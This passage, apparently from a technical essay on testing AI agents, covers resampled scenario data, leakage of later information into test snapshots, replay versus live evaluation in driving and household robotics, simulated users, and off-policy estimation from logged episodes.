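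That limitation is serious for the text an agent reads. A bad join in a series of loads causes a sudden jump, but in a customer's messages it causes a contradiction, such as thanks for a replacement that nobody has sent. Matching the wording of messages won't prevent this, because similar messages can belong to incompatible stories. A tester can resample when customers write or how long outages last, but should keep each conversation whole.

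### Solar power after dark

A resampled series can have nearly the right average and still contain impossible values. Wang and Kimbrough (2025), in *Resampling Methods that Generate Time Series Data*, tested two methods on hourly records from 2021 for PJM, which operates an electricity grid in the eastern United States. They wanted many plausible versions of one year to test how a planned energy system would perform under each. For each combination of method and one of two settings, they generated 1,000 versions each of the year's solar output, wind output and demand.

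The *nearest-neighbour* method fills each hour based on the hours before it. In the smaller setting, it takes the previous five hours, finds the 20 most similar five-hour stretches in the year, and copies the value that followed one of them. Some of the resulting series contained solar power at night. Wang and Kimbrough note that similar stretches can lead to different next values. For example, the five hours before sunrise are dark, like the five hours before midnight, so the method could copy the first output of the morning into the middle of the night.

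Their other method, the *symmetric block bootstrap*, compares the five-hour window centered on a given hour with other such windows, picks one of the 20 most similar, and copies its middle value. Despite its name, it draws single hours rather than whole blocks. None of its solar series produced power at night, because a midnight hour has to match hours with darkness on both sides.

| Solar output in the smaller setting | Recorded year | Nearest-neighbour | Symmetric block |
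|---|---|---|---|
| Mean output (megawatts) | 673.3 | 672.7 | 671.2 |
| Correlation between values 24 hours apart | 0.895 | 0.867 | 0.895 |
| Power at night | No | In some series | No |

The symmetric method has a slight bias, because windows that resemble an extreme hour tend to be less extreme. Comparing only the means would therefore favor the other method, even though it produces scenarios with solar power at night. The correlation between values a day apart indicates that the symmetric method is better.

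The settings also determine how much the sampled years differ from the recorded one. With the symmetric method, solar output was at least 5% below the corresponding recorded day's on about 25 days a year. With nine-hour windows and a choice of 100 matches, there were about 89 such days a year. Wang and Kimbrough acknowledge that the amount of variation is partly up to the analyst, so neither number is an estimate of how often such days will occur.

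They then combined solar and wind by pairing synthetic series at random. In a hypothetical system with far more of both, supply fell short of demand on 64 days in the recorded year. The combined series had between 61 and 69 such days. Each synthetic series follows the recorded year hour by hour, so random pairing preserves the broad relation between sun and wind in that year. But the solar and wind series depart from the recorded year independently of each other. A day that is both cloudier and calmer than the recorded one occurs only by coincidence, so the range of 61 to 69 may be too narrow.

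The symmetric method uses values from later hours to choose the current one. This is harmless for weather, because the tester can generate the whole series before the run starts. The method could not generate a customer's replies, because the later part of the conversation depends on the agent's actions and so does not exist yet.

### Generating causes before effects

Putting timestamps in the right order does not make one event the cause of another. Sahu and Arora (2026), in *What Could the Agent See at 19:05?*, describe a system at Microsoft that generates office scenarios spread over emails, chats, incident reports and code. It starts by searching real material, such as support tickets and interview notes, for situations that recur across several documents. A language model then expands one of these situations in four steps, with a person approving each:

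1. The people involved, including what each of them may see.
2. The plot, which sets out what triggers what and where the turning points are.
3. The timeline, which gives each event in the plot a time and an application.
4. The documents that these events would produce, such as emails, tickets and code changes.

For the refund test, the people might be a customer, a warehouse worker and a payments clerk. In the plot, the warehouse ships a cracked bottle, the customer finds the leak and asks for a refund, and the clerk meanwhile suspends refunds to gift cards. The timeline puts the delivery on Monday, the complaint on Wednesday and the clerk's notice of the suspension at 14:05 that day. The model writes the complaint only after the plot and timeline are set, so the complaint can mention the crack.

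Sahu and Arora report that going straight from people to a timeline reliably produced a collection of unrelated events. This lesson from practice is plausible, but they give no measurements of how much the order helps.

A timeline written in advance works only if the agent's actions do not change what happens next, as when it answers questions about a situation. If an agent repaired a fault at 19:10, a timeline in which an engineer repairs it at 20:38 would stop making sense. For an agent that can change events, the tester can write external events in advance but has to generate everything else during the run.

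To keep events in order, the tester can draw each one from probabilities that depend on the current state. Delecki and colleagues do this for random influences on a system, such as sensor errors or a push on a balancing pendulum, which they call disturbances. At each step $t$, the simulator draws a disturbance $z_t$ from a distribution $d(z_t \mid s_t)$ that depends on the current state $s_t$, so the probability of an episode includes this factor for every step.

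The condition on $s_t$ rules out effects without causes. At the shop, "the bank rejects the refund" has probability zero until the agent issues a refund, and "the customer complains that the money is late" has probability zero until some days after that. When an agent reaches a state that only its own actions can lead to, events specific to that state become possible.

The state can also make what happens at one step depend on what happened at the step before. Suppose the payment service is down 5% of the time. If the tester draws each failure independently, an agent that meets a failure and retries twice will find both retries blocked once in 400 cases. But suppose a real outage continues from one step to the next with probability 0.8, so that it lasts five steps on average. The tester can include "service down" in the state and set the probability of a failure at the next step to 0.8 when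 the service is down and about 0.01 when it is up. The service is still down 5% of the time, but both retries now fail in 64% of cases, so the tester sees far more often what the agent does when retrying doesn't help.

Delecki and colleagues say that the distribution $d$ should reflect how often disturbances occur in real operation, and that testers usually design it from data or expert knowledge. Conditioning $d$ on the state excludes events that cannot happen in that state, but the probabilities of the remaining events are only as accurate as the data or expert knowledge behind them.

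### What the agent could see at 19:05

A scenario with the right events in the right order can still reveal them too early. In Sahu and Arora's example, a payment service starts to fail at 18:42, when a monitoring tool opens an incident record. An engineer, Rohan, acknowledges the incident at 18:47 and at 19:05 adds a note about a recent configuration change. He then asks the agent about the incident's status and whether a fix is in progress.

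| Field of the incident record | At 19:05 | In the final snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Acknowledged | Resolved |
| Timeline | 3 entries | 10 entries |
| Root cause | None yet | Full explanation |
| Time resolved | Blank | 20:55 |

Test environments commonly hold a single snapshot of the data, taken after the scenario's last event. If the tester also grades against that snapshot, they will fail an agent that correctly answers "acknowledged" and pass one that answers "resolved".

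Deleting every record created after 19:05 does not solve the problem. The incident record dates from 18:42, so it would survive with its later contents intact, including the root cause that nobody had found yet. Sahu and Arora therefore rebuild each record as it stood at the chosen time. If $a$ is a record and $t$ the time, they write the rebuilt record as

$$\rho(a,t) = \Lambda\big(D(a,t),\,t\big).$$

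$D$ is a set of fixed rules. It removes comments and timeline entries dated after $t$, and it blanks any value whose own time is later than $t$ or that makes sense only after an event that has not happened yet. For example, the root cause is blanked because the incident has no resolution time. Three timeline entries remain, but the rules cannot determine the status because it has no date of its own.

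The system uses $\Lambda$, a language model, only if $D$ has changed the record, and only for fields that need interpretation. From the three remaining entries, $\Lambda$ infers that the status was "acknowledged". It also replaces the final record's description, which mentions a merged fix and the restoration of service at 20:55, with one that mentions an error spike under investigation and a suspected configuration change.

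A language model may give different output each time, which would make scores vary for reasons unrelated to the agent. Questions can only refer to moments on the timeline, so before testing starts, the system rebuilds every record as it stood at each moment and stores the differences from the final version. During a test, it merges the stored differences without using a model. It also removes everything the person asking isn't allowed to see. Priya, a product manager who follows the incident only by email, receives the first message at 21:00, so an agent working for her at 19:05 should find nothing about the incident.

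Storing the rebuilt records makes the test repeatable, but the records may still be wrong. If $\Lambda$ leaves a hint of the later fix in the description, every agent will see that hint in every run. Sahu and Arora say that how to validate a rebuilt past and how heavily to rewrite free text remain open problems. If someone changed an incident's priority from low to high and the tool kept only the new value, the old one cannot be recovered from the final record. And if someone edited a description without leaving a date, $D$ may find nothing to change, and then $\Lambda$ never examines the text.

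A tester who controls the simulation can avoid reconstructing past states by generating events in order and saving the state after each one. With real records, the tester can use dated backups to check the reconstruction method: reconstruct a past state from the latest version, then compare it, field by field, with a backup from that time.

### Checks on sampled scenarios

**Autocorrelation.** The autocorrelation at lag $k$ is the correlation between values $k$ steps apart. The tester computes it for real and sampled series at lags that matter for the task, such as one hour, one day and one week for electricity. Events such as tool failures can be coded as 0 and 1. Some difference will arise by chance, so the tester should compare it with the variation among the sampled series. In Wang and Kimbrough's solar data, the average daily autocorrelation of the nearest-neighbour series was 0.028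 below the recorded value, a gap too large to explain by chance because the standard deviation between those series was 0.002. Autocorrelation can miss a few impossible values, so the tester should also compare the range of values at each hour.

**Waiting times** include the time between a customer's messages, the time from order to delivery and the length of an outage. The tester should compare their whole distributions, because a few long waits may matter most. Wang and Kimbrough cite an earlier study of wind power that used Markov chains, which generate each value using only the one before it. The synthetic wind had the right distribution of values but led to lower estimates of the storage an energy system would need. The calm spells were presumably too short, which comparing waiting times would reveal.

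**Event order.** For each pair of event types, the tester counts how often one comes before the other in real logs and in sampled scenarios. Some sequences, such as a delivery before its order, should never occur. A few may appear in real logs because of faulty clocks, and the tester should correct these before using the logs as a standard.

Kim and colleagues automate a stricter comparison for driving, using an algorithm that searches labelled recordings for stretches that a given scenario program could have produced. It checks that the program allows the opening scene and then each car's behaviour at every step. A program about avoiding a stationary car can match a recording in which a car follows its lane, changes lane and follows the lane again, but not one in which the car turns left. A match shows that something similar has happened at least once, but not how often. If nothing matches,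 the scenario may be impossible or may be absent from those recordings.

**Later information.** For every record the agent can open at time $t$, a program can check that no date is later than $t$ and that fields such as "time resolved" are blank where they should be. It can also search the text for names and reference numbers that first appear later in the scenario. In the incident example, an engineer opened a code change at 20:10, so any mention of it in a record the agent can open at 19:05 is a leak. The search should cover every application, because a chat message can reveal information that the incident record leaves out.

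Such a search can miss reworded facts, so a person or a separate language model should also read the free text and try to guess what happened after time $t$. Correct details that nobody could have inferred at time $t$ point to a leak. The tester can measure how reliable the search is by planting known later facts in a sample of records and counting how many the search finds.

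## Testing on recorded histories and in live runs

A tester can run the agent on the scenarios or show it recordings of earlier runs. In a *live test*, the agent's actions determine what it sees next. In a *replay test*, the agent reads a recorded history up to some step and proposes an action. The tester scores the proposal without carrying it out, then moves to the next step of the recording. Engineers who test self-driving cars call live tests closed-loop and replay tests open-loop.

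Replay tests need no working database or simulated customer, cannot issue a real refund by mistake, and give every agent exactly the same histories. Williams and colleagues used this kind of test to forecast ChatGPT's misbehaviour. The weakness of a replay is that the agent being tested did not take the actions that produced the history.

### What a replay leaves out

Suppose an old agent handled the return of the water bottle in four actions. It asked for the order number, looked up the order, asked for the customer's consent and called the return tool. A tester then runs a new agent through this recording. Its first two actions match, but its third is to call the return tool without asking for consent, and the tester marks an error. The recording continues with the customer agreeing to a question that the new agent never asked. The new agent reads this and correctly calls the return tool.

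The replay therefore shows one error in four actions. In a live run, the third action would have changed the order's status to "return requested" before the customer could object, so the fourth situation in the recording would never have come up.

Replays can also be too strict. If the new agent searches the return policy before asking for consent, a grader that checks for the recorded action will count this harmless search as an error.

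Let $g(h_t, a_t)$ be the score for taking action $a_t$ after history $h_t$, let $\pi_b$ be the agent that produced the recordings, and let $\pi_e$ be the agent under test. The two tests estimate

$$\text{replay: } \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{h_t \sim \pi_b}\,\mathbb{E}_{a_t \sim \pi_e(\cdot \mid h_t)}\big[g(h_t,a_t)\big], \qquad \text{live: } \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{h_t \sim \pi_e}\,\mathbb{E}_{a_t \sim \pi_e(\cdot \mid h_t)}\big[g(h_t,a_t)\big].$$

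The agent under test chooses the actions in both. Only the source of the histories differs.

### Ten steps with a 5% error rate

Suppose an agent works for ten steps and has a 0.05 probability of making an error at each step until its first error. After that, the probability rises to 0.30 for every remaining step, perhaps because the agent keeps relying on a wrong order number.

If the recordings come from a human who made no mistakes, every history in the replay is clean, and the estimate from replay is 10 × 0.05 = 0.50 errors per episode.

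In a live run, the history at step $t$ is still clean only if the agent got through the previous $t-1$ steps without an error, which has probability $0.95^{t-1}$. The expected number of errors is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{10}\Big[0.05 \times 0.95^{t-1} + 0.30\,\big(1-0.95^{t-1}\big)\Big] = 3 - 0.25\sum_{t=1}^{10}0.95^{t-1} = 3 - 0.25 \times 8.025 = 0.99.$$

| Step | Chance that the history is clean | Error rate in replay | Error rate in live runs |
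|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.050 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.050 | 0.096 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.050 | 0.142 |
| Errors per episode | | 0.50 | 0.99 |

The live figure is about twice the replay figure, and the gap widens as episodes get longer. Over 50 steps, the replay predicts 2.5 errors, while live runs produce 10.4.

A replay can also overstate the number of errors. Suppose the recordings come from an older agent that makes its first error with probability 0.10 per step instead of 0.05. More of the histories then contain errors, and replaying them predicts 1.37 errors per episode for the new agent. The prediction would be 0.99 only if the recordings had the same share of clean histories as the new agent's own runs. Testers can reduce the bias by regularly replacing old recordings with new ones from live runs of a recent version.

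A tester can predict the agent's success rate from clean recordings if a single error ruins the whole task. The agent then succeeds only if it completes all ten steps without an error. At the 5% error rate measured in the replay, the probability of that is $0.95^{10}$, or 60%. The replay gives wrong results when the number of errors matters or when the agent can recover. Experiments are needed to measure how much a real agent's error rate rises after a mistake.

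### Replay and live scores in driving

Self-driving research has compared recorded and live tests most thoroughly. In the simplest replay test, a system sees a recorded scene and predicts the car's path, and the score is the average distance between that path and the human driver's. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for seven systems that had both this score and a live score from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in a driving simulator. The live score multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and other violations.

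The system with the smallest distance from the human path, 0.73, had the second-worst live score, 38 out of 100. The system with the best live score, 66, had a distance of 0.92. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between distance and live score, but the seven pairs of values they list give about −0.14. With so few systems, neither value differs reliably from zero. Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that a small network could match the best replay scores on one dataset using only the car's own speed and acceleration.

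Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of the field, give four reasons why the scores disagree:

1. A replay puts the system in situations that a human driver got into, while a live run puts it in situations of its own making.
2. A replay often penalises a path that is different from the recorded one but equally safe.
3. Other road users in a replay do not react to the system.
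4. A live score also depends on chance, on the simulator's physics and on the software that turns a planned path into steering and braking.

The fourth reason is that the simulator in a live test can make a good system look bad. A disagreement between the two scores therefore does not by itself show that the replay was wrong.

Newer replay tests check whether a planned path would be safe, which avoids much of the second problem. NAVSIM, one such test, takes a recorded scene, asks the system for a plan covering four seconds, and checks it against the recorded traffic. Its score is

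$$\text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C} + 5\,\text{EP}}{12},$$

where NC measures avoidance of collisions that are the car's fault, DAC measures whether the car stays on the drivable surface, TTC is a margin of time before a possible collision, C is comfort and EP is progress along the route. Because the first two factors multiply the rest, a plan that ends in a crash scores zero, much as a crash can end a live run.

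Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM scores and live scores across eight systems that had both. A live test takes hours per system, and they describe replays as orders of magnitude faster. This combination of agreement and speed is the best argument for replay tests, because a developer with dozens of versions could quickly discard the weak ones and run only the rest live.

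With eight systems, however, a rough 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.55 to 0.98. The systems also differ widely in quality, with live scores from 46 to 89, which makes them easier to rank. The three with the highest replay scores, 91.6, 92.0 and 93.5, had live scores of 67, 89 and 83 respectively. Replay scores therefore separated poor systems from good ones but did not identify the best system.

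SafeDrive, the system with a live score of 67, had the best collision score of all. Wang and colleagues conclude that it drives too cautiously and loses points for slowness in live tests. This explanation is uncertain, because they also say that the version of the live score used for these eight systems records slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit. Still, progress was the best single predictor of the live score, with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.45 for the collision measure. Multiplying just NC, DAC and EP predicted the live ranking as well as the full formula did.

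*iPad* (2025), a paper on another driving system, reports the same comparison for training checkpoints, which are copies of a system saved at different points in its training. Across 20 checkpoints for each of two versions, the overall replay score and the progress score rose with live performance, but the collision scores fell as live performance improved. This may be because real drivers react to a car that pulls out, while recorded traffic drives on as if the car were not there. A replay measure can thus be mildly useful for comparing different systems but misleading for choosing between checkpoints of one system.

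Replay results can also track live results. Wang and colleagues cite work from Waymo, a self-driving car company, in which replay error and live failure rate followed a regular curve as developers gave models of a single design more data and computing power. The relationship did not hold across designs, so a tester who wants to rely on a replay score should first check it against live runs of the same kind of agent.

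### A household robot that changes the household

A household robot affects the same people for weeks, while a car mostly shares the road with strangers for a few seconds, so the robot's actions have more time to change what it sees. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, tested robots that fetch and put away objects without being asked. Their data describe the routines of three simulated households over several weeks. Earlier researchers had scored such robots by replay, comparing each predicted action with what the recorded person did next.

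Patel and Chernova instead let the robot's actions change the simulated home, and they use two kinds of simulated user. One follows the recorded routine but skips tasks the robot has already done and fetches objects from wherever the robot left them. The other uses a language model to decide whether to accept each unexpected action, undo it or move the object elsewhere. The table shows the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with unhelpful actions and missed chances to help.

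| Method | Replay | Live, scripted user | Live, language-model user |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| STREAK | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

Both methods lost more than half their score in live runs, where their actions had consequences. One reason, as in the ten-step example, is that a misplaced bowl leads to a kitchen unlike those in the training data, where the robot is more likely to make another mistake. Another is that Patel and Chernova retrained each method every five days on everything that had happened, including its own mistakes. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, since the live F1 is based on what the user did in response and the replay score is based on matches with a recording.

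A live test can also show an agent creating extra work for the user, which a replay cannot. With the language-model user, STREAK caused 1.6 extra user actions for every action in the normal routine. With the scripted user, it saved 20% of the user's actions. Patel and Chernova's own method, designed for live use, saved 18% with the language-model user and 31% with the scripted one.

### Scripts, recordings and simulated people

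The two methods in the table swap ranks depending on which simulated user lives in the house. The simulated user is therefore part of the test, like the tools and the database, and a score from a live run reflects both the agent and the parties that responded to it. Testers mainly simulate users with fixed scripts, recorded behaviour or language models.

| Who responds | In the refund test | Advantage | Typical distortion |
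|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | The customer gives the order number when asked and accepts store credit after two refusals | Same answer every time | Cannot handle a question that nobody foresaw |
| Recorded behaviour | The customer's messages come from an old conversation | Real wording and real timing | Answers questions that the agent never asked |
| Language model | A model plays a customer according to written instructions | Can answer anything | May be more patient, better informed or more obliging than real customers |

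Recorded behaviour can still be useful in a live test if the recorded parties would have behaved much the same whatever the agent did. In *DriveE2E*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt 15 real intersections in a simulator and filled them with traffic from 800 scenes filmed by roadside cameras. The tested car drives itself and sees the results of its steering, but all other traffic follows its recorded path. They replayed the recorded traffic because simulating reactions for so many vehicles would make large tests impractical, and because existing models of reactive drivers can be unstable at busy intersections and lack reliable tests of realism.

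The drawback is that recorded cars don't react to the tested car. If the tested car brakes earlier than the original driver did, a recorded car behind it may drive into it. The tester should not count that crash as the agent's fault. This compromise rarely works for a customer-service agent, because the recorded customer messages stop fitting after the agent asks its first unexpected question.

A scripted user is easiest to reproduce but can hide failures, because it responds only as scripted. Patel and Chernova's scripted user never undoes a robot's action immediately. It picks up a misplaced bowl later, at the usual time, so a robot that keeps misplacing bowls cannot start a cycle of moving and undoing. Their language-model user can undo actions immediately, which makes this cycle possible, and STREAK's score fell sharply with that user.

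This does not make the language-model user the more accurate of the two. A real person would probably switch the robot off long before it more than doubled their work. Patel and Chernova call for studies with real users to check their simulated one. They also point out that the simulated user's goals never change, whereas a person who no longer has to lay the table may start on something else.

Williams and colleagues blamed their largest forecasting errors mainly on such gaps between simulation and reality. The direct way to check a simulated customer is to give the same scenarios to real people and compare the outcomes. Suppose the agent succeeds in 80% of runs with simulated customers and 70% of runs with real ones. With 100 separate runs of each kind, the standard error of the difference is 6.1 points and the 95% interval is about −2 to 22 points, so even a fairly large difference could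 go unnoticed. With 400 runs of each kind, the standard error falls to 3 points.

Simulated customers can be less realistic if the tester only wants to compare two agents. If both agents do ten points worse with real people, the simulation still ranks them correctly. The ranking can be wrong when one agent depends more than the other on a habit of the simulator. For example, an agent that never asks for the order number will do well if simulated customers always volunteer it, and badly if real ones don't. Comparing average success rates may not reveal this, so the tester should also compare how often simulated and real customers volunteer information, object to a refusal or give up.

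Real people also differ in ways that an average doesn't show. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, had seven students use a health coach based on a language model and rate its replies from 1 to 5. The average rating fell from 4.36 in the first five turns to 4.12 after the fifteenth, and replies that used a tool scored lower than those that didn't. Seven students cannot represent all users, but a simulated user that never loses patience would not reproduce even these simple patterns.

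### Estimating a new agent's performance from an old agent's logs

Live tests with real people are slow, and some actions are too risky to try. Companies often have thousands of logged episodes from an older agent, with known outcomes. In *off-policy evaluation*, a tester can reweight these episodes so that they stand in for runs of the new agent.

The *importance weight* of an episode is its probability under the new agent divided by its probability under the old one. Both probabilities contain the factors for drawing the scenario and for the environment's responses. If the scenarios and environment stay the same, these factors cancel, as Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, note for the environment's part. What remains is a product over steps:

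$$w(\tau) = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid h_t)}.$$

The estimate of the new agent's performance is the weighted mean of the logged outcomes:

$$\hat{\mu}_e = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(\tau_i)\, f(\tau_i).$$

The weighted estimate has the correct expected value, because multiplying an episode's old probability by its weight gives its new probability. The tester does not need to know how the environment works.

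Suppose the old agent asks for consent half the time and the new agent asks 90% of the time, and they are otherwise identical. Recorded episodes in which the old agent asked get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and the rest get 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If 90% of the episodes in which it asked succeed and none of the others do, the old agent's success rate is 45%. The weighted estimate for the new agent is 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.9 = 81%, the same rate it would achieve in live runs.

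Importance weighting uses an old agent's logged episodes to evaluate a new agent. It gives more weight to episodes in which the old agent happened to act as the new one would. Unlike a replay, this accounts for the different histories the new agent would reach.

#### Actions missing from the logs

The method fails if the new agent does something that the old agent never did. Suppose the new agent starts 30% of its episodes by searching the return policy, but none of the old agent's logged episodes start that way. No weighting of the log can represent these searches, so the estimate covers only the other 70% of the new agent's episodes and treats the rest as if they contributed nothing. The weights then average about 0.7 instead of 1, which is a useful warning sign.

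*Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation* (Yu, Li and Zhou, 2026) states the usual *coverage condition*, which requires the old agent to have some chance of reaching every combination of state and action that the new agent can reach. The paper adds that even when this condition holds, a finite set of logs may lack some of these combinations. If the old agent has no chance of reaching a combination, collecting more logs from that agent will never supply it.

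Coverage is particularly difficult for text. A request for consent can be worded in countless ways, and two language models may tend to use different wordings. Each model may give the other's wording a tiny probability, which technically satisfies the condition, but the logs will contain almost none of the new agent's likely sentences. The tester may also not know the probabilities, because the company that runs the old model does not publish them or has withdrawn the model.

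Grouping actions by type can reduce the problem. Ozolcer and Bae described each turn of their health coach only by the tool it used (none, web search, code or email) and whether the reply was concise or detailed. They trained a classifier to estimate how often the old coach made each choice. The grouping assumes that wording within a type does not affect the outcome.

Ozolcer and Bae also weighted each turn separately and capped the weights at 50 so that no single turn could dominate. Capping reduces noise but gives too little weight to the turns that the new policy would favour most. Weighting turns separately corrects for the choice made at the current turn but not for the old coach's influence on the earlier conversation. A replay has the same weakness, so Ozolcer and Bae do not claim to give an unbiased estimate of a policy's long-run value.

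Their results show how fragile such estimates can be. Always using a tool had the highest combined score, 0.304 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524), compared with 0.044 for never using one. But always using a tool scored worse on both of the separate measures they reported, an objective score and user satisfaction, so the conclusion depends on how they weighted and combined those measures. The estimates also suggested that constant tool use would harm users with low health literacy and high confidence in their abilities, but a subgroup drawn from seven students can contain only a few people.

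### How quickly long episodes use up the logs

Weights waste data even when the logs cover everything. If a few episodes carry most of the weight, the estimate depends on those few. The *effective sample size* is roughly the number of equally weighted runs that would give the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx \frac{N}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}.$$

The approximation holds because the weights average 1. In the consent example, the mean squared weight is 0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 1.64, so 1,000 logged episodes give about as much information as 610 runs of the new agent.

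The agents in that example differ at only one step. When they differ at many steps, the ratios multiply. If the ratios at different steps are independent, the mean square of their product is the product of their mean squares. Suppose it is 1.1 at each step. That is a small difference between agents: if the old agent chooses equally between two actions, the new one chooses one of them 66% of the time. Over 50 steps the mean squared weight is

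$$1.1^{50} \approx 117.$$

| Steps | Mean squared weight | What 10,000 logged episodes are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 9,090 runs |
| 10 | 2.6 | 3,860 runs |
| 50 | 117 | 85 runs |
| 100 | 13,781 | Less than one run |

A tester who can do 100 live runs would therefore learn more from them than from 10,000 logged episodes of 50 steps each. The effective sample size computed from the logs can also be too high, because episodes with very large weights are so rare that the logs may not contain any.

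The differences are far larger for real language-model agents. Liu and colleagues compared pairs of agents in four text environments and found that the episode weights spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. They also used the standard methods to rank versions of an agent, supplying the old model's token probabilities, which a tester would often lack. Plain importance weighting usually ranked the versions in nearly the reverse of the correct order, with an average rank correlation of −0.61. A common correction, dividing by the sum of the weights, left estimates that depended on a single episode.

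### Weighting by visits to each state

The weights explode because each one describes a complete episode. If the outcome is a sum of scores for individual steps, a tester can instead weight each step by how often the new agent reaches that situation compared with the logs. In Li, Bi and Ding's notation, $d^{\pi_e}(s,a)$ is the share of the new agent's steps in which it takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps counting for less, and $q(s,a)$ is the corresponding share in the data. The weight is

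$$w(s,a) = \frac{d^{\pi_e}(s,a)}{q(s,a)}.$$

This is one ratio, however long the episode, so it does not grow with every step in the way that a product does. Li, Bi and Ding prove that, under certain conditions on how accurately the tester knows the two shares, the mean squared error is at most a constant times

$$\frac{\Psi(q)}{n}, \qquad \Psi(q) = \sum_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi_e}(s,a)^2}{q(s,a)},$$

where $n$ is the number of episodes and $\Psi$ is the mean squared weight. As before, the data lose value in proportion to the mean squared weight.

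This method requires the Markov assumption, and each state must recur often enough for the tester to estimate how frequently each agent visits it. A grid position in a maze meets both requirements. For a language-model agent, using the whole history as the state satisfies the assumption but gains nothing, because the ratio for a complete history is the product of the step ratios so far.

To benefit, the tester has to summarise the history, for instance by recording whether the agent has looked up the order, the customer has consented and the item has been returned. If the summary omits something important, such as the customer's growing impatience, the estimate will be biased by an unknown amount.

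Yu, Li and Zhou trained a network on many artificial decision problems whose correct answers they could compute, so that it learned to estimate a new policy's value from limited logged data. They report better estimates than standard methods in four domains, including one based on sepsis treatment. Their method needs a finite table of states and actions, and they did not test it on language-model agents.

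### Running the new agent in a learned environment

A tester can also run the new agent in a simulated copy of the environment, learned from the logs. The agent sees the results of its own actions, as in a live test, but no real customer or database is involved. The copy must be accurate in the situations the new agent gets into, which may be rare in the logs. A small mistake in one simulated response becomes part of the history and can cause a larger one later.

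Liu and colleagues built such a model for language-model agents. It first converts each observation, such as a web page, into a list of numbers. To produce the next observation, it starts from random noise and removes the noise in stages, a technique called diffusion, best known from image generators. This generates the whole observation at once, whereas a language model would write it word by word, and an early wrong word could cause errors in the rest. The agent reads the result and chooses an action, and the model then generates the next observation.

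They tested this on HotpotQA (questions that require combining several documents), ScienceWorld (science tasks in a text world), ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) and WebShop (online shopping). They built the environment model without data from the agent under evaluation. They then made five versions of each agent, which took a random action with probability 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and compared the model's ranking of these versions with their ranking in the real environment.

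| Agents compared | Versions | Rank correlation with live results | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, one agent | 5 | 0.90 | 0.11 to 1.00 |
| ScienceWorld | 5 | 0.82 | 0.00 to 1.00 |
| ALFWorld, first agent | 5 | 0.67 | −0.91 to 1.00 |
| ALFWorld, second agent | 5 | 0.80 | 0.11 to 1.00 |
| WebShop | 5 | 0.90 | 0.11 to 1.00 |
| HotpotQA, two agents | 10 | 0.81 | 0.23 to 1.00 |

All six correlations are positive, which none of the five older methods achieved. But the intervals are very wide, and most of the comparisons are easy. A tester could guess without any logs that an agent that acts at random three times out of four will usually do worse than one that never acts at random. Choosing between two competent agents is harder, and only the last row includes two differently trained agents.

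In the real environment, the response depends on the history and the action, whichever agent took it. Liu and colleagues' model also steers each observation towards futures in which the new agent's actions are likely, which could make the simulated environment more favourable to the agent than the real one. The steering helps with ranking, since removing it lowered the correlation for WebShop from 0.90 to 0.30. But a ranking would not reveal this bias if every version benefited equally. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether the predicted scores were correct in absolute terms.

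The method needs access to the internals of the agent's language model, because it feeds numbers directly into the model and uses the model's probabilities for steering. A company could do this with its own agent but usually not with one it rents. Liu and colleagues suggest ranking many agents in the learned environment, then doing a small number of live runs with the best ones or those too close to rank.

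### Adding targeted trials

If the logs lack certain situations, the tester can collect a few new episodes that contain them. Li, Bi and Ding work out how to choose these trials. They assume that the tester knows the new agent's action probabilities and can run other policies in the environment. The procedure has five steps:

1. Estimate from the logs how the environment moves from one state to the next.
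2. Use this estimate to calculate how often the new agent would visit each state and take each action.
3. Find the pattern of visits for the trials that, combined with the logs, makes the mean squared weight $\Psi$ as small as possible.
4. Derive a policy that produces this pattern, run a batch of trials with it, and add the results to the data.
5. Repeat with the improved estimates, usually for three rounds, then weight all the data by state visits.

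The third step may consider only patterns that the environment allows. If $x(s,a)$ is the share of visits to state $s$ with action $a$, $d_0$ is the distribution of starting states, $P$ gives the probabilities of moving between states, and $\gamma$ is the factor, below 1, by which each later step counts for less, every state must satisfy

$$\sum_{a} x(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,d_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} x(s',a')\,P(s \mid s',a').$$

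This is the balance of visits, starts and arrivals described earlier, written as an equation. The patterns that satisfy these equations are exactly those produced by policies that depend only on the current state, so the fourth step can always find such a policy.

As a simplified example of the effect, suppose disputes about refunds make up 20% of the new agent's steps but only 1% of the steps in the logs, and treat everything else as a single category. The tester can use 1,000 episodes in total. The agent must greet the customer, look up the order and refuse the refund before a dispute can begin, so suppose disputes can make up at most 35% of a trial's steps.

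| Data | Disputes in the combined data | Mean squared weight | Approximate worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 logged episodes | 1.0% | 4.65 | 215 runs |
| 900 logged, 100 runs of the new agent | 2.9% | 2.04 | 490 runs |
| 900 logged, 100 trials with 35% disputes | 4.4% | 1.58 | 630 runs |
| 900 logged, 100 trials with 50% disputes (impossible) | 5.9% | 1.36 | 740 runs |

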